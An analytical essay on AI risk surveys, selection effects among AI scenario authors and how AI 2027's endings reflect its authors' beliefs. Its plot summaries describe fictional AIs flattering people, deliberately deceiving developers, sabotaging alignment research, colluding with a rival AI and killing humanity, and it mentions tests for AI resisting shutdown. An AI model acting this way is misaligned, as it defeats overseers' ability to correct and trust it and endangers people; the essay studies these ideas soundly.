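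A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team writes that the answers told "a very different story" from the idea of a field fixated on existential threats. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry most about something far more likely. When AI Impacts had researchers rate a list of dangers, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

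Researchers at the AI companies don't agree with each other either. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities. It describes AI researchers as divided over the risks, the timing and even the possibility of AI improving itself, which drives the plot of *AI 2027*.

### Economists, forecasters and security officials

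The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. This mix is closer than the summit's to the range of people who write AI scenarios, since it includes the professions behind the RAND set and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*.

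These experts give much lower figures, though for a different outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts their estimate of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by mid-century. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2100 if AI advances rapidly by 2030. The institute defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That includes a plague that kills a billion people, even if humanity recovers, but excludes a permanent AI takeover that kills no one.

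For an earlier LEAP report, the panel predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that events most resembled the rapid scenario. The report's wording made this look like the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after a critic pointed out the error in the online discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. The two figures can differ, because an expert who was 60% sure of rapid progress might still expect her colleagues to disagree about whether it had happened. Multiplying the conditional 10% by 23% therefore doesn't give an overall risk.

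In a survey for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of national security experts judged the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at least as high as they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. Of the respondents, 47% had worked in the US defence department and 36% in the State Department, according to the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. The result combines respondents' views of the risk with their tolerance for it, so the majority may include officials who see a 1% risk and will accept none, as well as officials who see a 40% risk.

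### Which figures can be compared

The last column of the table rates how well each result can be compared with the summit survey.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median or combined forecast | Mean | Comparable with the summit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% | Baseline for risk |
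| 655 published AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | Yes, roughly |
| 1,321 published AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | The same, with no deadline | 5% | 16.2% | Partly |
| 661 published AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | The same, through loss of control, with no deadline | 10% | 19.4% | Partly |
| 1,580 published AI researchers | December 2024 | AI catastrophe, with no deadline | 10% | – | Loosely, as the exact question is unclear |
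| Audience at a Harvard event | Published 2026 | AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 40–60% | 50.5% | Loosely, as the audience chose to attend |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Published 2026 | AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 2% | – | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Undated | Catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100, if AI advances rapidly | 10% | – | No |
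| 59 summit attendees | February 2026 | Year with an even chance that AI can do over 90% of jobs | 2033 | 2034 | Baseline for dates |
| 1,714 published AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Year with an even chance that AI can do every task | 2047 | – | Loosely; about 2040 in the same format |
| 774 published AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Year with an even chance that AI can do every occupation | 2116 | – | Loosely |

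The best available comparison is therefore the summit attendees' 25% against the researchers' 5%, but the 25% needs adjusting because the summit question covered every cause. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey attributed about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid. If summit attendees divided their 25% the same way, about 17% would be due to AI, more than three times the researchers' figure. Most attendees probably attribute a larger share to AI, which would widen the gap.

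### Whether argument closes the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether discussion brings the groups closer together, as it should if they disagree only because one has missed the other's arguments. In 2022 it held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions) estimated the same threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The two groups still disagreed widely. Globaia reports that the tournament's median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Individual answers varied much more, with the middle 90% ranging from about one in a million to 37%, even without the seven people who answered exactly zero.

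In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for an eight-week "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find the source of their dispute. All the concerned participants were specialists, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. They read background material, debated online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

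Everyone estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which the institute defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned (11) | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical (11) | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times theirs at the end. Even that small convergence was partly due to outside events, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their continued disagreement.

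The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. In the institute's example of a good crux, someone who puts the risk at 25% sees a 20% chance of a certain event. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. For at least half the participants in each group, the best question was about that informative or more so.

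But a question can matter a great deal to each side without narrowing their disagreement. One of the best questions for narrowing it was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, would find before 2030 that AI could operate autonomously and resist attempts to shut it down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

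The two sides disagreed mostly about the longer term. They differed over how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They were much closer on the chance of AI causing severe harm within the next thousand years, which included extinction, a major fall in population and very low wellbeing. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Many sceptics therefore had serious worries about AI but expected the worst to take longer than a human lifetime.

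The two groups also started from different assumptions about the world. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and expected more intelligent AI to be as dangerous to us as humans were to those mammals. It was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics considered a poor basis for forecasts. An AI scenario is this kind of argument, so adding detail is unlikely to persuade the sceptics.

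Both sides expected their peers to influence them. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether people like them would change their minds by 2030. The institute favors the explanation that people would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, though they might also be conforming.

The collaboration was small, and the institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't represent experts in general. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, paid for the project, and its staff helped find the concerned participants. The definition excluded permanent disempowerment without a collapse. One reader who otherwise shared the concerned group's outlook estimated that extinction made up about a fifth of the probability of extremely bad outcomes from AI, so the concerned group might well have given a higher figure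 for the summit's question.

Still, most of the disagreement remained after everyone in the experiment had weeks to argue about the same question. Sarma and colleagues describe the same pattern in the wider field, where people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk and timing.

### From communities to individual authors

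None of these surveys specifically sampled scenario authors. The summit results don't name the respondents, so we can't tell how many of the 44 named authors in the sample of 19 works were among them. The community's median also isn't a safe guess for any one author, because the middle half of attendees' estimates ranged from 14% to 50%.

Authors may also differ systematically from their colleagues. People who spend a year writing about an AI takeover could be more worried than the typical summit attendee, or they could be more likely to think a warning can still change the outcome. Six of the 19 works come from outside AI safety and the AI laboratories. Policy analysts wrote some of these, and their views of risk are probably closer to the LEAP panel's than to the summit attendees'.

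A direct test would ask all 44 authors the same question, with one definition of doom and one deadline, and compare their answers with their endings. Nobody has done this, so the evidence about their beliefs consists of figures they have given in interviews, essays and posts, using different definitions of doom.

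## How people come to write AI scenarios

Most people who have a view about the future of AI never write a scenario. Those who do usually think the subject is urgent, expect big changes soon enough to tell a story about them, and know a good deal about the technology. They also need time, somewhere to publish, and people willing to criticise their drafts. Worried people are probably more likely to meet several of these conditions. If so, scenario authors will be more worried on average than the people around them, even if writing a scenario doesn't change its author's views. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because we are more likely to see some cases than others.

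The AI Futures Project and CFG have given the fullest accounts of the process, so the evidence for each hurdle comes from a few people describing their own work. Nobody seems to have interviewed people who thought about writing a scenario and gave up.

### Urgency and short timelines

The AI Futures Project opens its fundraising page on Manifund by complaining that "many people in influential positions are barely paying attention to AGI". It adds that even people who work on the problem make foreseeable mistakes because they lack a detailed picture of how events might go. Lifland gave AXRP a similar reason for writing AI 2027. People kept saying that there would be some sort of AI takeover, and he found it "kind of crazy" that nobody had worked out what it would look like. Someone who puts the risk at 1% might be just as annoyed by vague talk, but would have less reason to spend a year writing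 a scenario.

Kokotajlo left a philosophy PhD to work at AI Impacts, then moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk and later to OpenAI. According to his profile on the AI Futures Project's blog, he quit OpenAI because he lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI.

Authors also tend to write about futures in which AI advances quickly. Lifland's median estimate for the time between an AI that can automate coding and superintelligence is two years, but he sees a roughly 20% chance that it will take more than ten. He told AXRP that these slower futures are sometimes harder to analyse, and that they feel less pressing because "we can do stuff about them later". In 2025 his team considered adding an ending with longer timelines to AI 2027, partly to show that it was not confident of AGI by 2027, but put the chance of making new endings a priority at only 25–50%. The team's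 next big scenario was AI 2040, in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in.

Slow change is also hard to tell as a story. Among the 19 works in the sample, *AI as Normal Technology* is the best-known one that predicts AI will spread slowly, and it is mostly argument. In their review of forecasting, Sarma and colleagues call a long stagnation in AI plausible and say it would substantially alter the strategic picture, but they do not develop that scenario.

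Urgency can affect which futures authors include, even in a set of scenarios meant to cover a range. The CFG authors began with nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 possible combinations of answers, and discarded the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful AI models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They did not think such futures were unlikely, but they thought misuse mattered more to policymakers.

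Some people doubt that writing AI scenarios is worthwhile. Someone writing as titotal published a long critique of the forecasts behind AI 2027. Lifland accepted some of the corrections but thought titotal too dismissive of this kind of work in general. People who are dismissive of such work are likely to write critiques rather than rival scenarios. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, it was the sceptics who distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, so doubts about the method probably stop more sceptics than worriers from writing scenarios.

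### Knowledge, time and a place to publish

Kokotajlo and colleagues list experience at OpenAI among the sources for AI 2027, and the project's fundraising page mentions industry rumours and conversations with experts. Inside knowledge is valuable because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the laboratories keep private the best data on how much AI is speeding up AI research. The need for inside knowledge doesn't favour worried people in particular, since Altman and Amodei have better access than almost anyone and both wrote hopeful essays.

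Outsiders have an easier way in. Lifland advises newcomers to start by criticising or extending someone else's work. He began with reviews of *What We Owe the Future*, a book about our duties to future generations, and of a report on whether power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence. Training programmes are another way in. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of AI 2040, went through MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and MATS's *Eli Lifland* lists Lifland as a mentor. Both routes involve engaging with the existing literature on AI risk, and someone who finds it unconvincing will probably drop out early.

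The main obstacle to writing a long scenario is time. Lifland wrote the first draft of what became AI 2027 in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined about six months later, and the three worked on it for another nine months, with Romeo Dean helping part-time. If the three did little else, the project took about three person-years. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again.

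Scenarios are slow to change because they take so much work to write. The dates in AI 2027 roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began. His median moved to a later date while they were writing, but Lifland said that shifting the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the team made few changes.

Some scenario projects need money for salaries. In 2025 the AI Futures Project asked for between $1.9 million and $4.7 million to keep going until the end of 2026 and hire up to five more people. Its launch post for AI 2040 suggests that the team may not write a third scenario because these "megaprojects" take so much time.

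The AI 2027 team promised thousands in prize money for the best alternative scenarios. AI 2027 got far more attention than Lifland had expected, but he was disappointed with the scenarios people sent in and thought few were of high quality. One possible reason is that a prize of that size doesn't pay for a year's work. People who disagreed may also have had no wish to write a scenario, or Lifland may have judged stories that contradicted his own harshly.

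Few organisations employ people to write AI scenarios, and many of their staff know each other. Forethought, which researches how to make the arrival of advanced AI go well, names three groups that worked on such questions and no longer exist: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Global Priorities Institute and a team at the funder Open Philanthropy. In an endorsement of Forethought, Kokotajlo says he would probably want to work there if he weren't at the AI Futures Project.

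Reviewers can change how a scenario ends. In their arms race scenario, the CFG authors first assumed that rivalry between states would lead to acute conflict. Experts suggested that a long standoff was also possible, and the published set includes both endings. The authors excluded people directly affiliated with industry from their expert group. They concede that some perspectives may still be underrepresented, partly because some key experts couldn't take part in such a time-consuming review.

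### How selection can change the average

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 1,000 people know enough about AI to write a scenario, and the more likely they think a catastrophe is, the more likely they are to write.

| Estimate of the risk | People | Chance of writing a scenario | Expected writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 0.1% | 0.7 |
| 10% | 200 | 1% | 2 |
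| 50% | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | – | 7.7 |

The average estimate among all 1,000 people is (700 × 2% + 200 × 10% + 100 × 50%) / 1,000, or 8.4%. Among the expected writers it is (0.7 × 2% + 2 × 10% + 5 × 50%) / 7.7, or about 35%. A reader who took the writers' average for the average of everyone who knows the subject would get a figure about four times too high, even though nobody had changed their mind or exaggerated.

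The result depends on people's chances of writing a scenario, which nobody has measured. The next table uses the same 1,000 people and changes only those chances.

| Chance of writing in the 2%, 10% and 50% groups | Expected writers | Writers' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 1% | 10 | 8.4% |
| 0.5%, 1%, 2% | 7.5 | 17% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 1% | 3.7 | 19% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 5% | 7.7 | 35% |
| 0%, 1%, 5% | 7 | 39% |
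| 1%, 10%, 50% | 77 | 35% |
| 1%, 1%, 0.5% | 9.5 | 6.2% |

The distortion disappears if everyone is equally likely to write. Making everyone ten times as likely to write produces ten times as many scenarios but leaves the average at 35%, because the average depends only on the ratios between the groups' chances of writing. The ratio between the two more worried groups matters most. Cutting the most worried group's chance from 5% to 1% lowers the average to 19%, while removing the least worried people raises it only to 39%, because they were writing very little.

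The last row shows the opposite effect. If the most worried people mostly do technical research or campaign for new laws instead of writing scenarios, the authors will be less worried than the population.

In the original example, the most worried people are 50 times as likely to write as the least worried. Several modest differences could produce a gap that large. If there are five hurdles, and the most worried are 2.2 times as likely to clear each one, they are about 52 times (2.2 to the fifth power) as likely to clear them all.

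### Why agreement between scenarios is weak evidence

When several scenarios end in an AI takeover, how much they confirm one another depends on whether their authors reached their conclusions independently.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an author is twice as likely to write a takeover ending if the risk is high as if it is low. A reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, then reads five scenarios that all end in takeover. If the authors worked independently, the odds double five times, and the reader should end up at 89%. If four of them took their reasoning from the fifth, the odds double only once, and the reader should end up at 33%. The evidence is weaker still if only worried people write scenarios, because takeover endings will then be common whether or not the risk is high.

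The real authors fall between these extremes. About 20 experts commented on the CFG scenarios, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, as well as Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who wrote the Canadian set. CFG also used AI 2027's projections of computing power as an upper bound for most of its own yearly estimates. If those projections are too high, some of the error could carry over into CFG's figures. However, CFG set its own growth rates, which range from 2.5 to 3.5 times a year depending on the scenario.

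Another member of the group, Tom Davidson of Forethought, built a well-known model of how AI could speed up AI research. He did this work for Open Philanthropy, as did Ajeya Cotra, who built an earlier model. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either one. An undetected mistake in such a model could appear in many scenarios, even if their authors never spoke to each other.

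People can easily overstate how independent a source is, even when they are watching for the problem. Sarma and colleagues warn about correlated errors, but they support their own conclusion about timelines with what they call an independent European assessment. RAND also published that assessment, and its authors include Juijn and Özcan, who had consulted Kokotajlo and Lifland for the CFG set. AI models from three companies drafted most of Sarma and colleagues' report. The team checked the drafts and says it stayed alert to blind spots the models might share.

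Successful scenarios may make future authors think more alike. Lifland thinks many people are now entering AI safety because of AI 2027, and that they have a clearer picture of the danger than they would have got elsewhere. That may be good for their research, but if they write scenarios, they will start from the same picture. Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology. Agreement among people with such different training would be much better evidence than agreement among authors who started from the same picture.

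### The charge of ideology

Some critics argue that authors write about AI catastrophe because they belong to a movement that already believes in it, and that such stories spread because they suit the AI industry.

The linguist Emily Bender (2025), in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*, applies the argument directly to AI 2027. Fan fiction writers borrow a world that someone else invented, so they can rely on readers who already know its rules. Bender thinks the AI 2027 authors borrowed theirs from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a group of overlapping movements that includes rationalism, the movement she places them in. She thinks they are so deep in this world that they probably don't notice they are borrowing it. She objects that they present a derivative story as original and as non-fiction in order to influence policymakers. She has nothing against fan fiction itself,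 and withdraws her earlier phrase "bad fan fiction" because she isn't a member of the fandom and can't judge.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared visions of the future that shape what institutions fund and regulate. It analyses one text from each camp: a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for those who fear extinction, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen for those who want to speed AI up, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute for critics of present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three camps treat the technology's path as largely fixed, which narrows the choices governments consider. None of the three texts is a scenario, and one text per camp is a small sample.

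Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed a much larger set of texts. They searched two academic databases for work on AI and existential risk and narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. They found many bold claims with little support and a habit of describing AI as if it were a person. Few papers discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They call this "strategic ignorance", meaning that writers leave out whatever would complicate the story. Their findings may not apply to AI scenarios, because they searched only journals, while most scenarios are published on websites. They also ran the search in September 2024, before most of the works in the sample of 19 appeared.

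*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) makes the claim about industry most clearly. Grba, an artist and researcher, argues that technology companies have built a culture of overpromising, and that existential risk research, which has received money from the technology sector, helps to spread it. On this account, even a frightening story advertises how powerful the product is. Grba accepts that views within the field vary and cites dissenters.

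The claim about ideology has some support as a description of who writes scenarios, since many authors come from a few connected communities. The claim about industry fits the essays by heads of AI companies better than it fits AI 2027. On the Manifund page, Neel Nanda describes Kokotajlo as a whistleblower who tried to walk away from large amounts of money, and the plan in AI 2040 would stop companies from building superintelligence for a decade. The critics also disagree about who belongs to the movement. Bareis and colleagues place Andreessen among the proponents from the longtermist movement and say he helped bring existential risk into American policymaking, while Oldenburg and Papyshev use him as the chief example of the opposing camp.

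### Expertise, knowledge and motive

One reply to the critics is that specialists in every field write about their specialty. Epidemiologists write pandemic scenarios, and few people ignore them for that reason. The critics do the same, since Bareis and colleagues work on the social study of technology and conclude that the debate needs more attention to social and political structures. The comparison with epidemiologists is limited, though, because they can check their ideas against past pandemics, while nobody has yet been able to check an AGI forecast against the event itself.

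Another reply is that people may worry because of what they know. If the 100 most worried people in the invented example are the only ones who have studied the subject closely, the writers' 35% might be a better guide than the population's 8.4%. Selection explains why the two averages differ, but it doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

Evidence is mixed on whether knowing more about AI makes people more worried or their forecasts more accurate. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration studied the subject for weeks and hardly changed their views. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, which found no difference between experts' predictions and non-experts'. That analysis covered only dates, so experts might still be better at judging dangers.

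An author's motives don't show that an argument is wrong. If AI 2027 overestimates how fast computing power will grow, the way to show it is to check the figures, whatever its authors believe about the long-term future. Bender's essay doesn't identify a particular mistake in the scenario, though she had already criticized the scenario in detail on her podcast.

An author's motives matter more where readers have to rely on the author's judgment. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their forecast through the end of 2026 relies heavily on extending existing trends, and that what follows is much less certain. When the story reaches late 2027, they compare their task to predicting the moves of a chess player far better than themselves. Both endings come after that point, so the authors' prior beliefs had the most room to influence the part readers remember best.

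## How one team's beliefs became the two endings of AI 2027

For AI 2027, the AI Futures Project built detailed forecasts of computing power and of how quickly AI would speed up its own development, but it had no comparable forecast of whether AI would end up misaligned. The typical team member already expected misalignment when the work began, and that belief is the main reason the team considers the AI takeover ending likelier.

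Other parts of the story match the authors' beliefs less closely. By the time AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was later than 2027. Many of the authors thought an AI that took over was about as likely to spare humanity as to wipe it out, yet in the race ending the AI kills nearly everyone.

### Who wrote what

The fullest account of how the team wrote AI 2027 is Lifland's interview with AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, released in August 2026. He recorded it before the team finished AI 2040, so some of the forecasts he mentions are older than the release date suggests.

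Kokotajlo says he supplied the overall vision and much of the main storyline, while Lifland and Larsen worked on every part. Towards the end, Larsen did a lot of the drafting and Lifland concentrated on forecasting when AI would automate coding and how fast progress would be after that. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and helped write those parts of the story. Scott Alexander spent much less time on the project than the others, but he rewrote several drafts, including the last. In his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander says he can't take credit for the forecast itself. The endings therefore mainly express the views of Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland.

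The forecasts influenced the story to different degrees. Dean finished most of the computing forecast early, and the team copied its numbers into the scenario. The authors listed several hypotheses about the AI's goals and used the one they thought most likely. The forecasts of dates came later and mostly explained choices the authors had already made, although they helped set the gaps between milestones.

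Whether the AI would be misaligned was a matter of judgment. Lifland told AXRP that misalignment was probably in the story because it was "the median view of our team going in", and that such views are hard to change. The team met at a whiteboard several times to work out what the AI wanted at each stage and why. In the final version, the AI first learns to flatter people, then develops goals of its own, and finally deceives its developers on purpose. Kokotajlo thought that if alignment succeeded, the AI would follow the written rules its company had trained it on, while Lifland thought it more likely to pursue what the developers had really intended.

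Lifland would like a proper forecast of how hard alignment is, and he has sketched a simulation that might provide one. It would start with the goals that a particular training process could produce, then estimate how strongly each safety measure selects among them. He thinks the hard part would be judging how likely an AI is to be misaligned at a given moment, and he doubts the rest of the simulation would be much use without a way to do that. He also described himself as confused about the chance that alignment will go well, so he is much less certain than the race ending sounds.

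### The vote that separates the endings

AI 2027 tells a single story up to October 2027, then splits into two endings. OpenBrain, the fictional American company in the lead, relies on an AI called Agent-4 for most of its research. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research, the work of giving AI the goals its developers intend. A whistleblower leaks the team's warning to the press. A committee of company managers and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival only two months behind.

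In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to carry on. Quick fixes remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose single goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins over politicians by giving them excellent advice. It then secretly makes a deal with China's AI, which is also misaligned, while the two governments believe they have agreed to a peace treaty. Robots build factories that make more robots until the AI no longer needs people, and it kills them in 2030.

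In the slowdown ending, two of the ten committee members vote the other way. OpenBrain goes back to a weaker kind of AI that reasons in plain English, which people can check. Outside researchers join the safety work, and the government arranges for OpenBrain to buy most of its American rivals' computing power. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and is aligned. China's AI is still misaligned, but the American one is stronger and gets it to cooperate in exchange for a share of the resources in space.

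*Our first project*, the AI Futures Project's launch announcement, calls this second ending "utopia (sort of)". One reason for the qualification is that 10 to 20 executives and officials now control the superintelligence. The authors describe how this committee might hand power back to democratic institutions or keep it for good, and they consider both plausible. Alexander wrote at the launch that rule by such a group could fairly be called "technofeudalism", even if its members were too divided to be very oppressive.

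### Why the hopeful ending depends on luck

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they "weren't trying to reach any particular ending". They finished the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would most plausibly happen next. Then they went back to the committee's vote and wrote the most likely path from there to a future in which humans stay in control. That account is credible, but their beliefs could still have shaped the first ending. Authors who expect misalignment will find a misaligned AI the most plausible next step, and the takeover follows from it fairly naturally.

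The team added the second ending partly to work out what success would look like. Lifland also told AXRP that the team worried a single ending would make them look more certain than they were, and hoped two would appeal to a wider audience.

For a while, the team tried to write a safer successful ending, in which alignment takes much longer than two or three months to solve. They couldn't find a version that seemed realistic, because a long slowdown required the American and Chinese governments to do things the team didn't expect them to do.

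In the ending they published, a few months happen to be enough, though even the characters can't be sure of that. The AIs write most of the safety tests, and the human researchers can't keep up. Some of the researchers beg for more time and don't get it. The authors attribute the good outcome to luck, hard technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles", and they say the ending's technical assumptions are optimistic.

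The team's difficulty in writing a safe ending partly reflects its beliefs about politics, but its method also made such an ending hard to reach. The hopeful branch had to begin in October 2027, when a misaligned AI was already doing most of the company's research and China was close behind. An agreement between the US and Chinese governments a year earlier would have left far more time, but the team had already written that year by choosing the most plausible event at each point.

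When an event either happens or doesn't, this rule leaves it out if it has less than a 50% chance. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause before AI reaches the point of no return, when humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. A team that shared his estimate and followed the rule would leave the pause out, and readers couldn't tell that the team had given it a 40% chance. AI 2040 avoids this problem by having governments do what they should instead of what they probably would.

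### Why the story stayed in 2027

The year in the title was originally Kokotajlo's median forecast. In 2024, he thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, which require planning and noticing one's own mistakes. AI companies had done little training on such tasks, so he thought a few more rounds of scaling might be enough to make AI good at them. He also couldn't find a benchmark that AI wouldn't master by about 2027 if current trends continued.

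Lifland expected AGI in the mid-2030s at that point. His median moved to about 2031 as he worked on the forecasts, partly because METR had begun to measure the length of software tasks AI could complete. Kokotajlo's median moved later, from 2027 to 2028. The gap between them shrank from roughly eight years to three, which is some evidence that working on the scenario changed its authors' views as well as expressing them.

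Changing the story's dates would have taken a lot of work, and Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely year. At the launch, Alexander suggested treating AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario", in which AI develops faster than in about four out of five of the futures the team thought possible. In another post from that time, he gave only about a 20% chance of things going as fast as in the story.

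The team also kept OpenBrain's big lead over its rivals to avoid rewriting. When Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and he assumed that would continue. The leading companies were closer together by the time of publication, but narrowing OpenBrain's lead would have affected every later part of the story. Lifland now thinks the team should have predicted the closer race.

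That assumption may matter more to the endings than the date does. In both endings, one AI that merges American and Chinese systems ends up running the world. Lifland thinks a small group would be less likely to gain all the power if several companies were evenly matched, because each could check the others. He is less sure what would happen if all their AIs were misaligned, since the AIs might cooperate against people.

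The early date may also have made the bad ending seem more plausible. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reviewed the scenario in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) and recalls, with some uncertainty, that Kokotajlo was much less pessimistic about how things would go if superintelligence arrived after 2030 than if it arrived earlier. If so, by setting the story in the most likely year instead of a later one, the team also chose a year in which its lead author expected things to go worse.

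### How the forecasts moved away and came back

The table shows the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland have given for various milestones. An automated coder is AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, reached when a company would rather use AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
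|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AGI in 2027 | AGI in the mid-2030s |
| April 2025, at publication | AGI in 2028 | AGI in about 2031 |
| Winter 2025–26 | Automated coder in 2029, AGI in 2030 | Automated coder in 2032, AGI in 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 | Slightly earlier than before |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

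In December 2025, the team released a new forecasting model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model published with AI 2027, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

Within months they started to move their dates earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person three years. After seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he lowered that to one year. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* in August made only small changes.

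The largest revision came on November 10. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the team's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The December delay was based on the assumption that AI would not help research this much so early.

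The update's six authors all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In AI 2027, one arrives that August. The team's simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and its full model, once adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. The authors also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

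The "five months ahead" figure measures only how much AI is speeding up AI research. On a broader set of predictions, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised that estimate to about 75%. METR's estimate was also imprecise, since METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The size of the revision is therefore much less certain than its direction.

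The team changed its forecast dates repeatedly but remained concerned about misalignment. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and call for an industry-wide pause. Readers therefore can't infer much from a new date, whether earlier or later, about which of the two endings the team expects.

### From probabilities to a single ending

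A story can follow only one outcome at a time, so its ending can't show how confident the author is. If authors always write the more likely outcome at each fork, someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 55% will write the same ending as someone who puts it at 95%. A reader who had thought every probability from 0% to 100% equally plausible for the author could now rule out those below 50%. The reader's best guess would be 75%, but the author's actual estimate could be up to 25 points higher or lower.

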